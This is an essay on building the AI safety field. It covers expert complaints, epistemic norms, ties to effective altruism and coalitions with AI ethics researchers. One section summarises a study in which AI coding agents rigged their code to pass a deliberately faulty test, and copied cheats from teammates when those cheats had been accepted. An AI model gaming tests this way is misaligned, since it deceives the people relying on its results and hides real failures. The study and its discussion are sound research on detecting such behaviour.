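*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is a series of interviews with 17 of the field's experts, who spoke between March 2023 and February 2024. One part, *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, groups their complaints:

| Complaint | People who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
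| The existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is probably bad | 5 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Too close to those companies | 3 |
| Campaigning for a pause is a mistake | 3 |
| Underrated the public and policy | 3 |

A count of "8" means that at least eight people held the view and thought it important enough to raise. The counts are not poll results, because not every subject came up in every conversation. The interviewer also asked specifically for mistakes, and most people can think of some when asked.

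Two of the people who complained about insularity wanted more contact with universities, because much safety research appears only on the field's own forums, where it spreads quickly but gets less peer review. Two others thought the field's programmers and mathematicians undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and economics, gave the example of engineers who assume that everyone shares a fixed set of "human values". She argued that social scientists see norms as something people keep producing through their dealings with each other. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI's American branch, suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because members preferred to work with like-minded people.

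Some of the experts wanted opposite remedies. Four thought certain voices in the field were too extreme or strange, while Krueger thought people were too scared to say that AI might take over. Three opposed campaigning for a pause and one supported it. Better communication training would not settle these disagreements, because they are about what the field should say.

### Where the jobs conflict

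Researchers use qualifications such as "in one model, under these conditions" to keep colleagues from drawing false conclusions, but an organiser who puts those words on a banner will lose passers-by's attention. Even protesters have found it hard to drop such qualifications, and Transformer described the demands at protests against superintelligence as "hedged".

How precise a message needs to be depends partly on what the listener will do next. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a forum post about reasoning well when recruiting, discusses the problem of people who find an argument confusing but accept its conclusion anyway. It quotes the safety researcher Rohin Shah: "incorrect arguments lead to incorrect beliefs which lead to useless solutions". Incorrect beliefs are a serious problem if the listener then spends three years on research. A voter who supports outside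 testing for a slightly muddled reason does less harm because she won't be designing the test.

Researchers' need for access to the companies causes a different conflict. According to Transformer, a university could train a language model on a few graphics chips less than a decade ago. Now the strongest models belong to companies, and a researcher who wants to look inside one usually has to work there or stay on good terms with the people who do. Several of the 17 experts worried about this dependence. Employees may want their own company to win the race, and some have signed contracts that restrict for life what they can say about the company. Adam Gleave of FAR AI, the nonprofit that published the interviews, wanted more voices independent of the companies, for example in universities.

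Evan Hubinger of Anthropic complained in his interview about Conjecture, a London AI start-up that had attacked responsible scaling policies. These policies are companies' own promises to add safeguards as their models become more capable. Hubinger considered them sensible, but Conjecture thought they did not go far enough. Both positions can be useful at once, since a company may offer more to a polite negotiator when it also faces a harsher critic. Daniel Filan, another interviewee, noted that people in AI safety have mostly worked from the inside, while environmentalists have mostly pressed oil companies from the outside. He found it hard to tell which approach was right.

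That combination works only if the two groups look separate, but many groups in the field share a donor. Leicht urges donors to distance themselves clearly from movement-building and objects that MATS has begun steering young people into it. If large donors took his advice, protests would have to rely on volunteers and small donations. They would have less money, but it would be harder for opponents to call them astroturf.

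Protesters can also be blamed for what others in the community do. Concern about safety helped to motivate the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, so a PauseAI volunteer has to explain why people from the same community are building the models. The field is now openly split over Anthropic for this reason. In the discussion under the interviews, one reader admitted cringing at PauseAI's protests because they would reflect on everyone in the field, and apologised for being a bit harsh. A PauseAI member replied that the protesters had only worn shirts, talked to people, handed out leaflets, held signs, given speeches and chanted.

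### One finding on its way from an experiment to a slogan

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) shows what people gain and lose as they pass a result along. Vaid gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks using tools) programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to rig their code to pass. An agent that could not finish the task honestly was supposed to stop and explain why.

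When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a file of their teammates' earlier code. Software marked any code in the file that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

People doing the four kinds of work might put the result like this:

| Who | Their version | What it adds |
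|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, against 4% after seeing only honest work | A measured effect |
| Strategist | Tests of single agents can miss what agents do in teams | A reason to care outside programming |
| Policy analyst | Evaluators should test agents in teams before release | Something a government can require |
| Campaigner | AI agents learn to cheat from each other | A sentence people remember |

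Some details of a finding are lost in the researcher's own abstract, before anyone else summarizes it. Vaid's abstract mentions six frontier models, but about four fifths of the 20,111 agents (counting an agent again in each round) ran on a single OpenAI model. The abstract leaves out Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. It mentions that cheating carried over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had started with an empty file. But the gap shrank to 39% against 32% when a fresh agent took over with the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated on it.

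A strategist needs to know why the agents cheated, and Vaid offers two explanations. First, agents may treat the word "accepted" as permission. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Second, a teammate's code may give agents a method that works. Agents cheated in 74 of 84 cases even after Vaid removed the labels from the file. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

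These explanations lead to different priorities. If permission matters most, better grading would solve much of the problem. If the method matters most, a rejected cheat is still dangerous as long as it stays in the shared file, and Vaid has not yet tested what happens when someone deletes it. The summary "agents copy each other" is accurate, but a funder could not use it to choose between the two lines of research.

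Anyone can repeat Vaid's main experiments by renting the commercial models, but outsiders can't read a leading commercial model's internal activity unless its owner lets them. Vaid therefore looked for the permission effect inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose inner workings are open to everyone. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49.

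Vaid's own recommendations are for engineers who build teams of agents. Vaid advises them to accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and to make sure a warning from an honest agent arrives before the system accepts a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the file had no labels, but 82% did if it marked the cheat as accepted.

A legislator could not write such details into a law covering every kind of work. A rule that agents must be tested in teams as well as alone is cruder, but it would probably still be useful after the current models are replaced, and the evaluators in the three December proposals in Congress could carry it out. A legal limit on cheating in Vaid's particular problems would be worse, because developers could train their models to pass those problems. Giving Anthropic special treatment because of this study would also be a mistake, since Vaid cites other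 researchers who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

The press covered the story within days. Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026) reported the 94% and 4% figures together, noted Claude's good behaviour, and explained that the researcher had planted the initial cheat in most of the experiments. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) said below its headline that the behaviour persisted on new problems, which is true of only some of the experiments.

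The campaigner's slogan leaves out the broken test, so listeners may picture agents plotting against their owners. A campaigner may also be tempted to mention the Hugging Face break-in alongside it, although Vaid's experiments don't explain that break-in. Researchers can make such misunderstandings less likely by writing the short version themselves. An accurate one, too long for a banner but short enough to give a legislator, would be "In programming tests, several OpenAI models usually cheated after a teammate got away with it, and one Anthropic model never did."

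Contact with the public can help researchers in return. Someone at a public meeting will probably ask whether this happens in real companies, which Vaid lists as an open question. A campaigner who keeps hearing that question can tell researchers and funders that people want an experiment to answer it.

### When one community trains, funds and checks itself

If researchers, strategists and funders all learned the subject from the same people, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), published in *First Monday*, describes the field as an epistemic community, one with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It argues that building the community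 and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds the forums. The student takes a job building language models and, in the evenings, reads safety papers that other members have posted on the forums. At each stage, the same people explain the problem and suggest what to do about it.

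In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Ahmed told Justin Hendrix that some professors had taken grants without asking what ideas lay behind the money, and that well-funded voices were crowding out others. Ahmed wanted researchers to disclose their connections as they would disclose money from the tobacco industry. Ahmed had also seen forum users advise each other to play down their own connections.

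Ahmed and colleagues explain how the field's beliefs spread, not whether they are true. Doctors also learn from a small number of schools and textbooks, and that does not make what they learn false. Ahmed is not neutral either, and told Hendrix that policymakers lose time when they listen to people with speculative fears. But insiders have made a similar complaint. Four of the 17 experts thought people in the field did too little thinking for themselves, and one of them, Alex Turner, complained of "hero worship" towards a few leaders.

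A common standard for checking claims would help even if people never agreed about the risks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) argues that safety researchers need stricter rules than other AI researchers because they are trying to show that something will not happen. A model that succeeds 99.9% of the time is excellent for most purposes, but a safety researcher has to worry about the other 0.1%. The paper proposes eight principles, including that researchers should register their plans in advance, report their failures, match the strength of a claim to its evidence, and commission at least one independent team to try to break any major safety result.

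In a pilot study of ten papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously but none cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample was small and Navaie was the only judge, but the 95% confidence interval for the true share of papers with such a check extends only to about 28%.

Vaid's study would do well on some of these principles and poorly on others. Vaid registered all 17 experiments in advance and promises to release the code and results with the published article. Other teams have found that cheating can pass between agents, but Vaid reports no outside repetition of these experiments. A campaigner who followed Navaie's rules would wait for one or mention that none has been reported. Waiting is a disadvantage when newspapers cover a study within a week. The delay could be short for experiments on rented models, but results from inside a company are harder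 to repeat because outsiders may not have the model. Navaie would let the company withhold material if it listed what it had withheld, gave its reasons and explained how a checker could get access.

### Whether the community should rank its priorities together

Shared rules about evidence leave people free to choose their own work, but some would like the community to also rank what most needs doing. Slattery (2023), in *Please help me sense-check my assumptions*, complained that newcomers could not tell who should do what, because the specialists who might know were too busy to explain. Slattery wanted to survey experts and publish the results, so that a newcomer might learn, for example, that 75% of experts wanted more engineers with a particular skill.

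Yonatan Cale, a software developer, asked how Slattery would pick the experts, since the survey would also include people who call themselves safety researchers but might be making the danger worse. Even 85% support for a line of research would not have persuaded him, because he thought a majority that large might favour work that makes AI more capable. Slattery answered that such a result would be very useful to know, and that ignoring experts would leave people with only their own intuitions.

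Another objection is that the ranking would breed groupthink. Suppose 60 of 100 experts rank interpretability first. Funders follow the ranking, courses emphasize its top choice, and most of the newcomers who find jobs are people who chose interpretability. Two years later, 80 of 100 experts rank it first. The second survey seems to confirm the first, even though nobody has learned anything new about interpretability.

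Slattery's suggested definition of an expert would make this worse, because it included people who had published a safety paper, worked at a relevant organisation or received funding for AI work. In a field with so few donors, a foundation that chooses whom to fund would also choose many of the voters.

A survey can still be useful if its organisers design it to find disagreement. They should collect everyone's answers before showing any results, and publish respondents' reasons and the full spread of opinion instead of a single list. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety*, a forum post about a poll of the field's leaders, usefully suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each group. Funders could also set aside some money for proposals that most experts rank low.

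### Three ways to organise the work

No study has compared the ways of dividing this work, so the choice depends on judging which problems would be worst.

| | One organisation that does everything | Separate organisations that coordinate | Narrow groups with their own constituencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a misleading slogan | The director can order it | Colleagues can only ask | People outside the group may not notice it |
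| Blame for one team's mistake | Falls on everyone | Spreads mostly through shared donors | Stays mostly with the group |
| Disagreement about a pause | Leaders have to pick a side | Each organisation takes its own position | Most groups need no position |
| Speaking about extinction | Part of the job | Some organisations specialise in it | Possibly nobody does it |

The Center for AI Safety comes fairly close to doing all these kinds of work. It has trained researchers, evaluated field-building programmes and published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. In such an organisation, a researcher can easily object to a press release in person. But the same researcher may be asking a company for access to a model while a colleague attacks that company in public. US law also limits how much lobbying charities can do, so the larger ones often set up a separate organisation for it.

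Separate organisations avoid that embarrassment but have to work harder to stay in touch. Among five organisations there are 10 pairs that need to share information, and among twenty there are 190. They need somewhere to do this, and it makes sense to start with facts and timing. For example, a research group could show campaigners a report two days before publication, and the campaigners could promise to correct any mistakes the group finds in their materials. Neither would have to endorse the other's demands. Ngo's advice in the expert interviews, to earn legitimacy by working openly, applies to these exchanges too.

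Leicht prefers narrow groups, and his model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by supporting legislation against sexual abuse images of children. He expects similar groups for workers or artists to resist capture because their members would really care about a specific cause. He also expects them to avoid blame for other people's protests, since the public would not see them primarily as AI safety groups.

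Encode's record fits this only in part. It also co-sponsored SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, which dealt with the field's central concerns. Nor did Encode's narrow identity prevent suspicion about who controlled it. In 2025 OpenAI, which Elon Musk was suing, subpoenaed the group to find out whether he was behind it.

Leicht's proposal is also open to his own warning about astroturf. He hopes narrow groups will give safety policy "cloud cover and political muscle". If safety donors set up an artists' group for that purpose, its opponents would be right to call it a front. The proposal is less open to that charge when artists organise themselves and a safety group offers them evidence. Extinction is a harder case because it threatens everybody and so has no natural constituency. Narrow groups can win protections for their members, but some other organisation would still have to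 campaign on the loss of human control.

For most purposes, separate organisations that share evidence look like the best of the three options, allied with narrow groups where those already exist. This limits the damage when one group makes a mistake, and it lets organisations disagree about a pause, a dispute no director could settle. But it also relies more than the other two on whatever keeps the organisations in contact.

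### Whether a shared goal is enough

Cathy Rogers says a common aim holds the climate movement together, even though its members include lawyers, scientists, investors and schoolchildren on strike. They disagree bitterly about some methods, especially nuclear power, but still see each other as being on the same side.

People in AI safety agree about what they want to avoid, but many of them want different things instead. Some hope to build superintelligence safely, and others hope nobody ever builds it. A researcher at Anthropic and a PauseAI marcher might both fear extinction but disagree about whether the researcher's next model is part of the solution. One reader of the expert interviews reported asking many people for a coherent picture of a good future with AI and hearing no good answers. A climate campaigner, by contrast, can point to a wind turbine as part of the alternative.

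The British campaign against the slave trade divided its work in a way that resembles AI safety today. Thomas Clarkson collected evidence from sailors in the ports, and William Wilberforce took the case to Parliament. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his life story, and hundreds of thousands of people signed petitions or gave up sugar. The campaign's London committee had chosen to attack the trade and leave slavery itself for later, although one member, Granville Sharp, wanted to attack both. The narrower goal was easier for very different people to support.

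After Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, campaigners disagreed about how quickly to abolish slavery itself. The national society founded in 1823 asked for gradual abolition. The following year Elizabeth Heyrick, a Quaker pamphleteer, demanded immediate abolition, and women's societies took up her cause. The Birmingham women's society threatened to withhold its donation to the national society, which dropped the word "gradual" from its name in 1830. The movement survived the dispute, but it was settled in large part by money and pressure from local groups, not by the shared goal.

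The comparison with AI safety fails in several places. Abolitionists could produce witnesses to a harm that was already happening, while the worst harm from AI has not happened and may never happen. Enslaved people also fought for themselves, and a large uprising in Jamaica at the end of 1831 added to the pressure on Parliament. Stopping slave ships did not take years of research, whereas AI safety depends on technical work that isn't finished. Clarkson was free to publish whatever the sailors told him. Many of the people who know most about the dangers of AI work for the companies that build it, so if the field splits between insiders and critics, the critics could lose much of their evidence.

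## Deciding how closely to stay tied to effective altruism

Many of the people who work on AI safety inside companies, and many of their critics, came to the field through effective altruism (EA). An organiser starting a group has to decide how much of that connection to keep. The connection can still bring in donors and able recruits, but since September 2026 it has also drawn attacks from the White House and the Pentagon.

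### What effective altruism supplied

EA goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes their idea as treating charity like a maths problem, by working out which causes save the most lives per dollar.

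Some members then applied the same reasoning to the distant future. Longtermists think protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that AI safety became a major focus for them in particular. In the early 2010s hardly anyone was working on the problem, so a small donation could pay for a large share of the work. In 2017 Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million, an EA-linked grant that looks odd now.

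Many recruits came through EA too. In a 2020 survey of people in EA and longtermist work, 42% of respondents mentioned local groups. In a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, university groups were the most common influence on respondents' careers. Most of these were probably EA groups, since AI safety groups hardly existed when the respondents were students. Neither survey covered students who lost interest after a few meetings, so the figures are better evidence of where the field's workers came from than of how well the groups recruit.

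EA also passed on habits of thought, such as comparing problems by size and looking for work that nobody else is doing. It encouraged people to act on their conclusions even at great personal cost. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who gave up much of his family's wealth so that he could speak freely. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a person.)

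Two events in November 2022 made people question AI safety's tie to effective altruism (EA). The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a court later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been the public face of EA and one of AI safety's largest new donors, so the field lost money as well as reputation. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people who had never heard of EA began to worry about AI.

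### The case for a separate field

In 2023 MacAskill wrote that AI safety had become big enough to need its own movement. "Movement" in this debate mostly means field-building, with separate conferences and student groups. MacAskill was mainly trying to protect effective altruism, whose members he feared would stop asking how to do the most good and assume the answer was AI. Local organisers were especially tempted to let this happen, because they could count new AI safety researchers but not people who had thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

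In the same year, Tom Barnes drew AI safety and EA as overlapping circles. Until about 2022, nearly all of the AI safety circle lay inside the EA circle, and afterwards much of it lay outside. Barnes wanted AI safety to grow among machine-learning researchers while EA grew through other causes and as a general movement. AI safety would then relate to EA roughly as global health does. Barnes called this rough speculation and did not draw the circles to scale.

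AI safety would have to move much further from EA to be as independent of it as global health is. One reader of Barnes's post pointed out that EA spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, when the world spent nearly $70 billion on development aid for health. EA's share was about 0.6%, so losing it would barely have affected global health. AI safety, by contrast, depends on Coefficient Giving for most of its grant money.

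University organisers had a more practical reason to separate. At MIT in the 2022–23 academic year, AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as EA programmes, after similar publicity. About two dozen students with strong results in international competitions or significant research experience joined the AI safety programmes, while very few such students joined the EA ones. Professors and graduate students were also more interested in AI safety. The organiser who reported these figures thought that many people working on extinction risk weren't primarily motivated by concern for future generations, so a group that began with moral philosophy was putting off people it could have recruited.

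ChatGPT appeared in the middle of that academic year, which must have helped the AI groups. Applications are also weak evidence about careers. Several people in the discussion knew students who had joined AI safety groups, failed to find safety jobs, and taken or applied for jobs making AI more capable. One participant guessed that the groups produced one such researcher for every 20 who went into safety, but another thought the proportion was higher. At Carnegie Mellon, few people went to both EA and AI safety events, so a university that closes its EA group can't assume that the members will move to the AI safety group.

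Some critics of the AI companies want to separate from EA for a different reason. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that EA is too entangled with the companies to restrain them, and too willing to let machines inherit the future. People find it hard to campaign against a company when their friends work there, and the personal ties between EA and the companies are close. Holden Karnofsky, a leading advocate of EA, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

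Leaving effective altruism would not by itself make the AI safety field more independent of AI companies, which can hire machine-learning graduates from any background. One person who had worked on several safety projects estimated that effective altruists made up less than a quarter of the teams that handle misuse at the leading companies, but more than 80% of the people on the least glamorous independent projects. This is only one person's impression, but if it is roughly right, the field could lose some of the people most willing to turn down a company salary by leaving effective altruism.

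### The political cost

Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. In September 2026, after several prominent people called for slower AI development, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused EA-linked organisations of belonging to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A White House memo said that EA preferred saving "shrimp over families", a jab at its work on animal welfare.

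Such critics still invoke Bankman-Fried. Nearly four years after FTX collapsed, Strom (2026) used him to criticise Anthropic in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, published on a conservative website. EA also has critics on the left. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified their hoarding of wealth. An organiser who wants support from both parties therefore gains nothing with either by using the EA name.

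EA's membership also makes it easy to attack. In the 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of members leaned left, about 69% were male and 75% were white, and their average age was 32. A group that recruits only from EA will struggle to resemble the public it hopes to represent.

It is harder to show that the attacks have changed public opinion about AI. Forlini reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks began, and cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Some of those Americans may never have heard of EA. People who had heard of EA did not always connect it with scandal. In a Rethink Priorities survey from 2023 or earlier, only 20% of them had heard of FTX. Organisers at leading universities found that most students saw FTX as a story about cryptocurrency.

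The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch EA, defends it in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026). He cites *The Economist* for the claim that most people familiar with EA's principles support it. But people who choose to learn a movement's principles probably sympathise with it more than others do, so the claim doesn't help an organiser predict how a stranger will react to the name.

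Legislators and officials may react more strongly than voters. Leicht describes officials who trace the funding behind the advice they receive. Dropping the EA name achieves little with this audience. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, and journalists still mention the old name and the link to EA. Scribner notes that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, yet critics keep using EA against Anthropic. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the criticism, but grants that safety groups are well funded too. Opponents this motivated will find the connection as long as the money comes from the same donors.

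### The case for keeping the tie

Arden Koehler, who directs the web programme at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made the case for EA in a memo published in September 2025. Koehler argues that nobody yet knows what will make the arrival of AGI go well, so the effort is more like a start-up trying out products than a factory making one. The people involved must therefore be able to notice that a plan is wrong and change it without waiting for instructions.

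Koehler also expects AI to raise moral questions that common sense doesn't settle, such as whether AI systems should have rights, while money, power and fashion tempt people away from doing what is right. A community that explicitly rewards moral behaviour can help them resist. EA offers this support, and because its aim is simply to do good as effectively as possible, its members can keep reconsidering what to work on.

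Koehler thought none of the alternatives was better. The rationalists, the community around LessWrong, are flexible, but they care more about reasoning well than about doing good. The professional AI safety community concentrates on concrete work and rarely goes back to first principles. Koehler could see a case for a new movement devoted to AI, but thought it would take too long to build and would probably fail.

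The main evidence for this view is the number of leading safety researchers with some connection to EA. MacAskill quotes a list by Caleb Parikh that includes Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda, Evan Hubinger and Adam Gleave. One critic replied that the argument is close to circular, because people who judge the importance of safety work by EA's standards will naturally find that people with EA's values do most of the important work. Parikh conceded that some people on the list would not call themselves effective altruists, and that EA might no longer be able to attract people like them.

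EA once changed its priorities in a way few movements do, moving from malaria nets to AI years before the subject was popular. Some members changed their minds reluctantly. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist attending an EA conference in October 2026, told AFP, in a report republished by eNCA, that he had found the interest in AI "a little bit off-putting" and was "totally wrong about it". But people who join today, when AI is already EA's most prominent cause, haven't had to show the same independence. One of Koehler's critics complained that EA's answer to AI risk was now always a good job at or near an AI company.

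Field-builders could test the claim by following members of EA groups and AI safety groups for several years. Koehler would have a strong argument if members of EA groups left a line of research after seeing evidence against it more often than members of AI safety groups did. The claim would look weak if they mostly followed whichever topic had the most funding.

### Why MacAskill changed his mind

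By October 2025, MacAskill thought the swing away from EA had gone too far. He wanted EA to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI, including problems that most AI safety groups neglect, such as AI-assisted coups, the welfare of AI systems and the governance of space. Hardly any fellowships trained people to work on these problems, but some employers were offering new technical safety researchers about $1 million a year, including shares.

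His argument about universities depends on timing. A typical member of a student group is 20 and needs about three years to start contributing to AI safety. Someone who joined in 2025 would start contributing in 2028, possibly too late to affect how companies build the first very powerful systems. Questions about political power or the rights of AI systems would still matter afterwards. The best objection he had heard was that interest in AI safety was booming, and a university with only an EA group would miss the students AI safety attracted. He ended up preferring to have both an EA group and an AI safety group where possible, with shared events.

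MacAskill also thinks that improving EA's culture now matters more than adding people and money. A footnote gives a simple model borrowed from economics:

Value = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here K is money, L is people, and A stands for culture, institutions and knowledge. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much money matters compared with people. If money and people both double, a 10% improvement in A adds twice as much value as before. Adding diminishing returns to the model makes the gain smaller but doesn't reverse it. The model doesn't show whether EA's culture is better than that of a separate AI safety community, which an organiser choosing between them needs to know.

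He also criticised EA leaders for worrying about their brand after FTX. He argued that EA would be controversial whatever they did, so they might as well say what they thought was true. The White House proved him right about the controversy eleven months later. He inferred that further controversy would do little harm, but this is less convincing for AI safety groups, because a policy organisation may need a Republican vote and can't control what EA's members say about shrimp welfare.

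### What has already separated

Student groups have separated from EA the most. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide based on the opinions of organisers at 13 universities, counts about 70 AI safety groups, up from almost none a few years earlier. Many of them grew out of EA groups. Kairos, a field-building organisation, took over a mentoring programme for AI safety group organisers from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the EA movement. Open Philanthropy, which had already passed the EA groups it funded to CEA, later closed its funding programme for university groups and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. Kairos accepts only groups focused on AI safety or policy into its Pathfinder fellowship and refers EA groups to CEA.

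The original source of the money changed less. Open Philanthropy gave Kairos $886,285 in October 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*. An organiser who gets a grant from Kairos may never have to mention EA, but a hostile journalist could still trace the money to an EA-linked foundation.

80,000 Hours has kept closer ties to effective altruism (EA). It has made AI its focus, but Koehler's team still planned to teach EA's ideas and point readers towards the community. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) kept a wider range of causes. In *Stewardship*, its strategy for 2025 and 2026, CEA committed itself to EA's general principles and decided against breaking up or changing its name.

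The Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes grew in 2025, even as AI safety built its own institutions. The centre's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that 20–25% more people took part that year, after declines in 2023 and 2024. In November 2026 its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that AI safety gets the most emphasis but that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", since global health has long received much more money.

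*The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. Members who work on other causes may also have less reason to stay. One wrote in 2026 that this group gained less from the community, socially and professionally, than it had in 2022.

| | What full separation would require | How far it has gone |
|---|---|---|
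| Student groups | Their own organisers, courses and grants | Largely done, through Kairos |
| Funding | Donors with no roots in EA | Separate channels, but still much of the same money |
| Events | Conferences where newcomers need no knowledge of EA | Partial; EA conferences still cover AI safety |
| Hiring | Recruitment beyond people whom EA veterans know | Partial; employers still rely heavily on personal references |
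| Brand | Names and messages that don't mention EA | Common, but political opponents ignore the difference |

A newcomer may not realise how much AI safety work still happens under EA's name. One person who had completed an AI safety fellowship didn't know that the 2023 EA conference in London would cover the subject until someone suggested going. Separate AI safety events would help people like that, but they would also reduce contact with people working on other causes, who may be the most likely to ask whether AI deserves so much attention.

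A member of CEA's groups team suggested a compromise in which effective altruists would go from a supermajority in AI safety to a large minority. They could still influence decisions, but they would have to persuade people who don't share their assumptions, and nobody could trust a colleague just for being a fellow effective altruist.

Most new student groups would probably do best to recruit as AI safety groups and teach EA's methods of comparing problems as one useful tool among several. If there are enough volunteers, a separate EA group can serve students who want to start with the wider question of which problems to work on. A policy group that needs votes from both parties has more reason to keep its distance from EA, and should look first for donors outside it. Until it finds them, it should publish its funders' names, because a legislator who discovers an undisclosed link will trust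 the group less than one who knew from the start.

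## Working with people who have other concerns about AI

Most people who worry about AI worry about something other than losing control of it. Researchers in AI ethics study biased hiring software, unions fear for their members' jobs, and rural residents object to data centres near local schools. A policy group that needs votes from both parties will probably need support from some of these people, so it has to work out what it could work on with each group.

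### How far apart AI safety and AI ethics are

AI ethics researchers look like natural partners, since they also publish on how AI systems go wrong. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often AI safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords, and had a language model remove the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They then studied co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set.

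Their main measure is homophily, the share of ties that join two people of the same kind. Suppose four safety researchers and four ethics researchers have ten co-authorship ties:

| Tie between | Number |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 5 |
| Two ethics researchers | 3 |
| One of each | 2 |

Homophily is (5 + 3) ÷ 10 = 80%. For the safety researchers alone it is 5 ÷ (5 + 2) = 71%, and for the ethics researchers it is 3 ÷ (3 + 2) = 60%. Both are lower than the overall figure because each group's smaller total still includes both ties between the fields.

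Whether 80% is high depends on the percentage that random ties would give. Eight people, four from each field, can form 28 pairs, and 12 of them are within the same field, so random ties would give about 43%. But in a group of nine safety researchers and one ethics researcher, 36 of the 45 possible pairs are between safety researchers. Random ties would then give 80%, so that figure would show no preference for people in the same field.

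Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Based on those three percentages, random pairing would give about 51%. They also compared their results with randomised versions of the network and found a difference far too large to be chance, so people in both fields do prefer to work with others in their own field.

The strength of that preference is unclear because 51% of the repeat authors belong to neither field. Each author was scored by how many of their papers' keywords came from the safety list and how many from the ethics list. Only authors whose keywords all came from one list counted as "pure", which gave 1,233 safety authors, 1,003 ethics authors and 2,328 "mixed" ones. The definition of homophily covers only ties between two safety authors or two ethics authors, so it is unclear how the analysis treated mixed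 authors.

The published percentages fit a calculation with only two kinds of author. But co-authors share their paper's keywords, so a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together. If Roytburg and Miller had dropped the mixed authors, homophily would have been 100%. They must have used looser labels for the network, perhaps by assigning each mixed author to the nearer field. The 83.1% figure therefore can't support their statement that over four in five collaborations join authors "exclusively focused" on safety or ethics.

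The mixed label is also very broad. A safety researcher with twenty papers counts as mixed if one abstract mentions hate speech or misinformation, both on the ethics list. Only 9.5% of the papers had keywords from both lists, so the label doesn't show that half of these researchers work on both sets of problems.

The paper's other well-known claim is that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The underlying results concern authors, not papers. The shortest chain of co-authors from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher passes through one of the best-connected 5% of authors 88.1% of the time. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the effect comes from having a few very prolific authors, as nearly every research field does, rather than from a few go-betweens holding the two communities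 together.

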